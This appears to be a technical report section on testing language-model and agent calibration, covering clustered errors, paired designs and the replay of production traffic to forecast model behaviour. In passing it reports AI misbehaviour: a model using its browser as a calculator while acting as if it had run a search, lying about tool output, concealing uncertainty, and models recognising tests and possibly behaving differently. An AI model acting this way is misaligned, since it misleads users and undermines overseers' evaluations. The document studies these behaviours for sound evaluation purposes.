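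If the model is calibrated, the expected average is zero, whatever the correction. If it is miscalibrated, wrong signs can only lower the expected result, so the estimate is on average no higher than the true error. A weak correction may therefore miss real miscalibration. When a test has several runs per task, all runs of a task should go into the same part of the data, because otherwise the held-out answers won't really be new (this last point is an inference).

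Simulation is a simpler way to check ordinary ECE. A program keeps the recorded confidences and randomly marks each answer right or wrong, so that an answer with 80% confidence has an 80% chance of being marked right. Repeating this many times shows the range of ECE that a calibrated model would produce with those confidences. An observed ECE inside that range isn't evidence of miscalibration.

### Steps, episodes and tasks

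An agent that reports its confidence in final success at each of 20 steps produces 4,000 ratings in 200 episodes. But all 20 ratings in an episode share one outcome, so the test has at most 200 independent outcomes.

At a success rate of 50%, treating the steps as 4,000 separate results gives a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{4{,}000}} \approx 1.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

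With 200 outcomes, the true margin is 6.9 points. The extra steps also don't reduce the chance error in ECE. If a bin holds 400 ratings from 20 complete episodes, a calibrated agent's expected gap between confidence and accuracy at 50% is about 0.09, the same as with 20 independent answers. With 400 independent answers, it would be 0.02.

Repeated attempts at one task aren't fully independent either. If each of $m$ tasks has $k$ attempts and outcomes within a task have correlation $\rho$, the attempts carry about as much information as

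$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *ClawsBench* measured a correlation of 0.48. At that value, 200 episodes made up of five attempts at each of 40 tasks are worth about 68 independent episodes. The correlation varies by benchmark. *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents in a game engine, found practically none between different tasks set in the same game world.

Ignoring such groups can make standard errors much too small. Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the usual one on a reading test with many questions per passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors from typical evaluations were 40% to 60% too small.

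Resampling by task, known as a cluster bootstrap, gives margins of error that take this into account:

1. Put every clean run, loaded run, repeat and step that belongs to a task into one group.
2. Draw groups at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test. Some tasks will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Calculate the difference between loaded and clean results in this new sample.
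4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Several agent studies already resample whole tasks for other measures. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) asked 284 questions at different points in 72 coding runs, but resampled the 72 software issues rather than the individual questions. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) resamples each task together with all its matched conditions. For ECE, the method shows how much the estimate varies between samples, but it doesn't remove the upward bias, because each new sample contains duplicates and has chance error of its own. The method also becomes unreliable with few tasks, and LOCA-bench has only 15.

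The evaluator also has to decide in advance whether to weight runs or steps equally. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) measured how much a method improved decisions about intervening in agent episodes. The improvement was 0.396 with runs weighted equally and 0.358 with all recorded points weighted equally, because runs with fewer points had improved more. In a calibration test, weighting steps equally gives long failed runs more influence on the result. AUROC across steps also needs a depth-matched comparison.

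### Difficulty that looks like an effect of load

Models are often more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, so if the loaded set contains harder questions, load will seem to have damaged calibration even if it had no effect. For example, a model might have 90% confidence and 90% accuracy on easy questions, but 70% confidence and 40% accuracy on hard ones, with or without load.

| Set | Easy | Hard | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
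|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80 | 20 | 80% | 86% | 6 points |
| Loaded | 40 | 60 | 60% | 78% | 18 points |

The gap triples purely because the questions differ. Using the same questions in both conditions prevents this, and it usually gives more precise results as well. If $A$ is a result under load and $B$ the clean result on the same item, then

$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

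When the paired scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of their difference. In *OpenGameEval*, an analysis that ignored the pairing could have separated two models only if they differed by at least 18.3 percentage points. A calibration test can follow the design of *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), which ran the same 40 tax cases five times in every condition, averaged the repeats for each case and compared the averages case by case.

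The natural paired measure of calibration is how much confidence minus outcome changes on each item. If this change has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 400 independent items give a 95% margin of error of 5 points. The 75 runs at one length of LOCA-bench would give a margin of 11 points even if they were all independent.

Pairing shows that load caused the change, but the model may be no more overconfident on loaded questions than on other questions it finds equally hard. Comparing loaded and unloaded questions at equal accuracy tests this (an inference). Suppose the clean set from the table has 60% accuracy and 82% confidence when run again under load, so that the gap grows from 6 points to 22. The evaluator then finds other questions on which the model has 60% accuracy without load. If the gap on those is 18 points, as it would be for a set of 40 easy and 60 hard questions, then 12 of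 the 16 added points are typical of questions that hard, and 4 are specific to load. The evaluator uses those 4 points to judge whether load distorts confidence itself, but an operator who relies on a fixed confidence threshold has to deal with all 16.

An evaluator needs separate runs for choosing questions and for comparing performance with and without load. For example, a model might answer each question in a set correctly 80% of the time. If the evaluator keeps only the questions it got right in one clean run and then tests them under load, accuracy will fall from 100% to 80% even if load has no effect. The model's confidence would probably stay about the same, so the test would show 20 points of extra overconfidence caused entirely by the selection. The evaluator can avoid this error by estimating difficulty from one batch of clean runs and taking the clean baseline from another.

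## Replaying production traffic

A controlled test can show which feature of a long context or episode changes a model's confidence, but the evaluator has to invent the material. Synthetic padding leaves out much of what fills a real context, such as a request that the user changed halfway through, an unfinished repair, or an old error message that no longer matters. Logs of real use contain all of this in realistic proportions. An evaluator can stop a logged conversation partway through and have a new model continue it.

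### Deployment Simulation

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used replay to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message (the prefix), and remove everything after it, including the old reply.
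2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Have a grading model label every reply according to fixed instructions. The share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After the release, grade real traffic in the same way and compare the rates.

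The study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about a tool's output. It used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, with the researchers finalizing them before looking at the outcomes.

If $\hat r$ is the forecast and $r$ the rate after release, the error factor is

$$\max\left(\frac{\hat r}{r},\ \frac{r}{\hat r}\right)$$

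OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecast rates differed from actual rates by a median factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 7. Some errors were much larger. GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, 21 times the forecast of 1.7. The method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

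When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from difficult prompts. However, Williams and colleagues couldn't show that the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

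To find the source of the errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own traffic. Because the model and the prefixes were the same as in real use, any systematic difference in rates had to come from the replay environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the largest error factor would have been about 2.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports median factors for this environment error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour. By then, OpenAI had changed the replay system so much that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5.

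### Whether a replay looks like a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently, so Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read conversations and judge whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations. The traditional evaluations were easy to recognise largely because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions, a format that many calibration items share.

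Later results are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of replayed runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models produced the original traffic, so some of the difference may come from the models rather than the replay. This measure also differs from the earlier one, in which a separate reader classified the conversation.

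### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent is harder because its next action may depend on files that have since changed or on a live service. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm that the test is supposed to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They took about 120,000 episodes in which OpenAI employees had used the coding agent Codex with GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5.5 write the final turn. The simulating model had four aids:

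- **The original episode**, so that it could repeat the recorded result when the new agent made the same call.
- **The codebase as it stood at the time**, in an isolated container where it could run commands.
- **A searchable database** of tool calls and responses from other conversations.
- **Read-only access** to network services.

The researchers measured realism by showing a judging model the real ending and the simulated one in random order and asking it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra aids and 49.5% with all of them, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. The researchers had refined the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, while also strengthening the judge. In the two later system cards, which used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, it picked the simulated ending about 42% of the time.

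A realistic simulated response can still be wrong, which matters more for calibration than for spotting misbehaviour. If a simulated search returns a convincing page that the real search wouldn't have found, the agent's confidence is based on invented evidence. The first agent's findings could also leak from the original episode into the results of a different search. An evaluator could limit both by using commands that actually ran in the container wherever possible and recording which responses the simulator made up.

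### Public substitutes

Outside researchers rarely have access to private logs. Williams and colleagues tested a public alternative, WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 by users who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. When they used 100,000 of these conversations as prefixes, the mean error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic. These means aren't directly comparable with the median of 1.5.

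WildChat contains few of the long interactions that matter for agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that about 67% of the conversations in their sample had at most two user turns, and 3% contained only a greeting. Error factors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents as for the others.

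Public records of coding agents have much longer histories. *SWE-chat* (2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions with prompts, tool calls and tool output, from developers who chose to publish their logs and are probably early adopters. *AgentLogs* (2026) has 635,886 sessions, nearly all by GitHub's Copilot agent, from 40,565 popular software projects. The TraceLab sessions, which showed how quickly agents' contexts grow, are unsuitable for replay because the published version omits prompts, tool inputs and the agent's output. Sheahan and Carroll call on AI companies to check public collections of agent sessions against their private traffic.

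### Why these forecasts don't measure confidence

Deployment Simulation predicts how often a grader will flag certain behaviours. It doesn't record the model's own confidence, so it can't show whether the model is calibrated. The category closest to calibration is "Conceals Uncertainty", in which a model presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 339 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 247. The previous model's rate, 244, would have been a better forecast.

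Even a perfect forecast for this category would be weak evidence about calibration. A model that is sure of a wrong answer isn't concealing anything, so the grader may not flag it. A badly overconfident model could therefore still have a low rate of concealed uncertainty.

An estimate that is off by a factor of 1.5 is useful for a behaviour that occurs in 0.02% of replies, but it is too imprecise for measuring calibration, which depends on the rate of ordinary mistakes. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence and is wrong 20% of the time, so it is calibrated on average. A replay that overestimated the error rate by a factor of 1.5 would give 30% and make the model look overconfident by 10 percentage points.

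### A replay that recorded confidence

In *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, Chhikara (2026) recorded models' confidence in a replay that used benchmark questions rather than real traffic. Each question came with three batches of passages in a fixed order, which mixed supporting evidence with distractors. Three models gave an answer and their confidence before reading any passages and again after each batch. Chhikara saved these responses and used them to test different rules for when to answer and when to retrieve more, without running the models again.

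Recalibration learned without passages didn't stay reliable as the context grew. For all three models, it was better than raw confidence after one or two batches of passages, but worse after three. A likely reason is that the passages made the models much more accurate. On HotpotQA, Mistral Small 4 answered 39.1% of questions correctly without passages and 83.0% with all three batches, so a correction learned without passages would probably lower confidence too much when all three batches were present. Recalibration learned on short prompts could fail in the same way on real agent histories, which contain useful evidence as well as distractors.

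The saved responses also show the practical effect of recalibration. The rule was to answer only if confidence reached 70% after up to three retrievals. On MuSiQue, another set of questions that require combining facts, Mistral answered 99.7% of questions with raw confidence and got 15.9% of those right. With recalibrated confidence, it got 45.5% of its answers right but answered only 7.3% of questions, so accuracy needs to be read together with coverage, as it does with refusals.

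### Three ways to test confidence on real traffic

No published study appears to have measured calibration by replaying production traffic. The three designs below are inferences from the methods above.

| Design | Source of the correct answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for confidence in the reply to the real request | A program, a person or a grading model | Many requests have no single correct answer |
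| Plant a question with a known answer in a real prefix | The evaluator, in advance | The question may look out of place |
| Compare confidence with later events | Tests, reviews or corrections | The recorded outcome belongs to the old model's work |

**Asking about the real request** changes the replay least. The new model replies to the last message, and the evaluator then asks it, in a copy of the context, how likely the reply is to be correct. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the confidence question left accuracy unchanged on eight tasks. But the question slightly shifted the token probabilities of base models, so it is best to measure those probabilities in a run without the question.

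An evaluator can also collect confidence ratings on old logs in which nobody asked for them. For one of their prompts, Li and colleagues gave a model only the first part of an episode and asked how likely the same line of work was to produce the correct answer. When the episode comes from a log, this method measures the model's judgement of another agent's work, which may differ from its confidence in its own.

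The earlier replies in a replay also come from the old model, but they are labelled as the new model's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares a model's confidence in the same answer when it is presented as the assistant's and as the user's. Running this comparison on a sample of replayed prefixes would show how much the label affects confidence. Relabelling the whole history as the user's would be less realistic, because in deployment the model sees its earlier replies as its own.

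When production traffic has no known answer to score against, the evaluator can **plant a question** by replacing the last user message in a real prefix with a question whose answer is known. The evaluator also asks the same question in an empty prompt, so any systematic difference in calibration comes from the real history. The question should fit the conversation, because a geography question in the middle of a software repair would look like a test. It could also be about the history itself, such as which test failed after the second change. For those questions, the comparison prompt should contain only the relevant excerpt and the question.

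Long histories may be rare in the logs, so the evaluator can deliberately sample more of them and then correct for this. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar correction for rare misbehaviour. If band $h$ of context lengths makes up a share $w_h$ of real traffic and has an overconfidence gap of $g_h$, the gap over all traffic is

$$g = \sum_h w_h\, g_h$$

Suppose 90% of requests have short histories and a calibration gap of 5 points, while 10% have long histories and a gap of 25. The gap over all traffic is 7 points. A random sample of 1,000 requests would include only about 100 with long histories. Drawing 500 from each band gives a much better estimate for long histories, and weighting each band by its share of traffic still recovers the overall gap. Both the overall gap and the gap for long histories are worth reporting, since the average hides most of the latter.

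**Comparing confidence with later events** works for tasks whose results eventually become known. *AgentLogs* links each coding session to its pull request (a proposed change to a project) and to what happened to that request. If a new model finishes the work differently, the recorded outcome doesn't apply to its version. The evaluator can instead have the new model rate the recorded work, or run the project's tests on the new model's changes. Acceptance is an imperfect sign of correctness, because maintainers reject some working changes and accept some faulty ones. If the project is public, the new model may also have seen the outcome in training.

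### Obstacles

The biggest obstacle for the first design is the lack of reference answers. Limiting the test to requests with checkable answers makes the sample less representative, while using a grading model adds that model's mistakes to the results. If a model reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, but the grader rejects a tenth of its correct answers, measured accuracy is 72%. The model then looks overconfident by 8 points although it is calibrated. Having people grade a sample of the answers would help estimate this error.

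Privacy limits which histories an evaluator can use. For the ChatGPT forecasts, Williams and colleagues included only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They removed identifying information automatically and published only totals and comparisons. They also left out business accounts, Codex and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. These exclusions probably removed many of the longest contexts. Removing names can also delete evidence a question depends on, so evaluators need to check that planted questions about the history still have an answer.

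Replaying a single reply doesn't show how a model's confidence changes as it builds on its own mistakes. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve forecasts of misbehaviour, but single replies may still not be enough to measure calibration. An evaluator could let the new agent continue to the end of the task with simulated tools, but the further the agent departs from the recorded episode, the less the record helps the simulator.

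Traffic can also change with the model. Users may give a more capable agent longer and harder tasks, so old prefixes would understate the load it will face. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to system prompts and other settings may explain part of this. They suggest using the most recent traffic. For calibration, the evaluator should also repeat the test on new traffic after release.

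Finally, the confidence question may reveal the test, since few users ask for a probability from 0 to 100. If it is asked only after the model has answered, it can't affect the answer, but it can still affect the rating. Evaluators can have a separate model classify the prefixes as tests or real use, with and without the added question, and compare the results with those for real traffic. They can also recalculate the overconfidence gap without the runs in which the model mentions a test, though this misses models that recognise a test without mentioning it. When OpenAI did this for misbehaviour, GPT-6 Astra's reduction in severe flags relative to GPT-5.6 Sol changed little, from 53% to about 57%. Token probabilities don't require an added question, so a developer with access to them can record them in an unaltered replay and check whether load affects them in the same way as the stated ratings.
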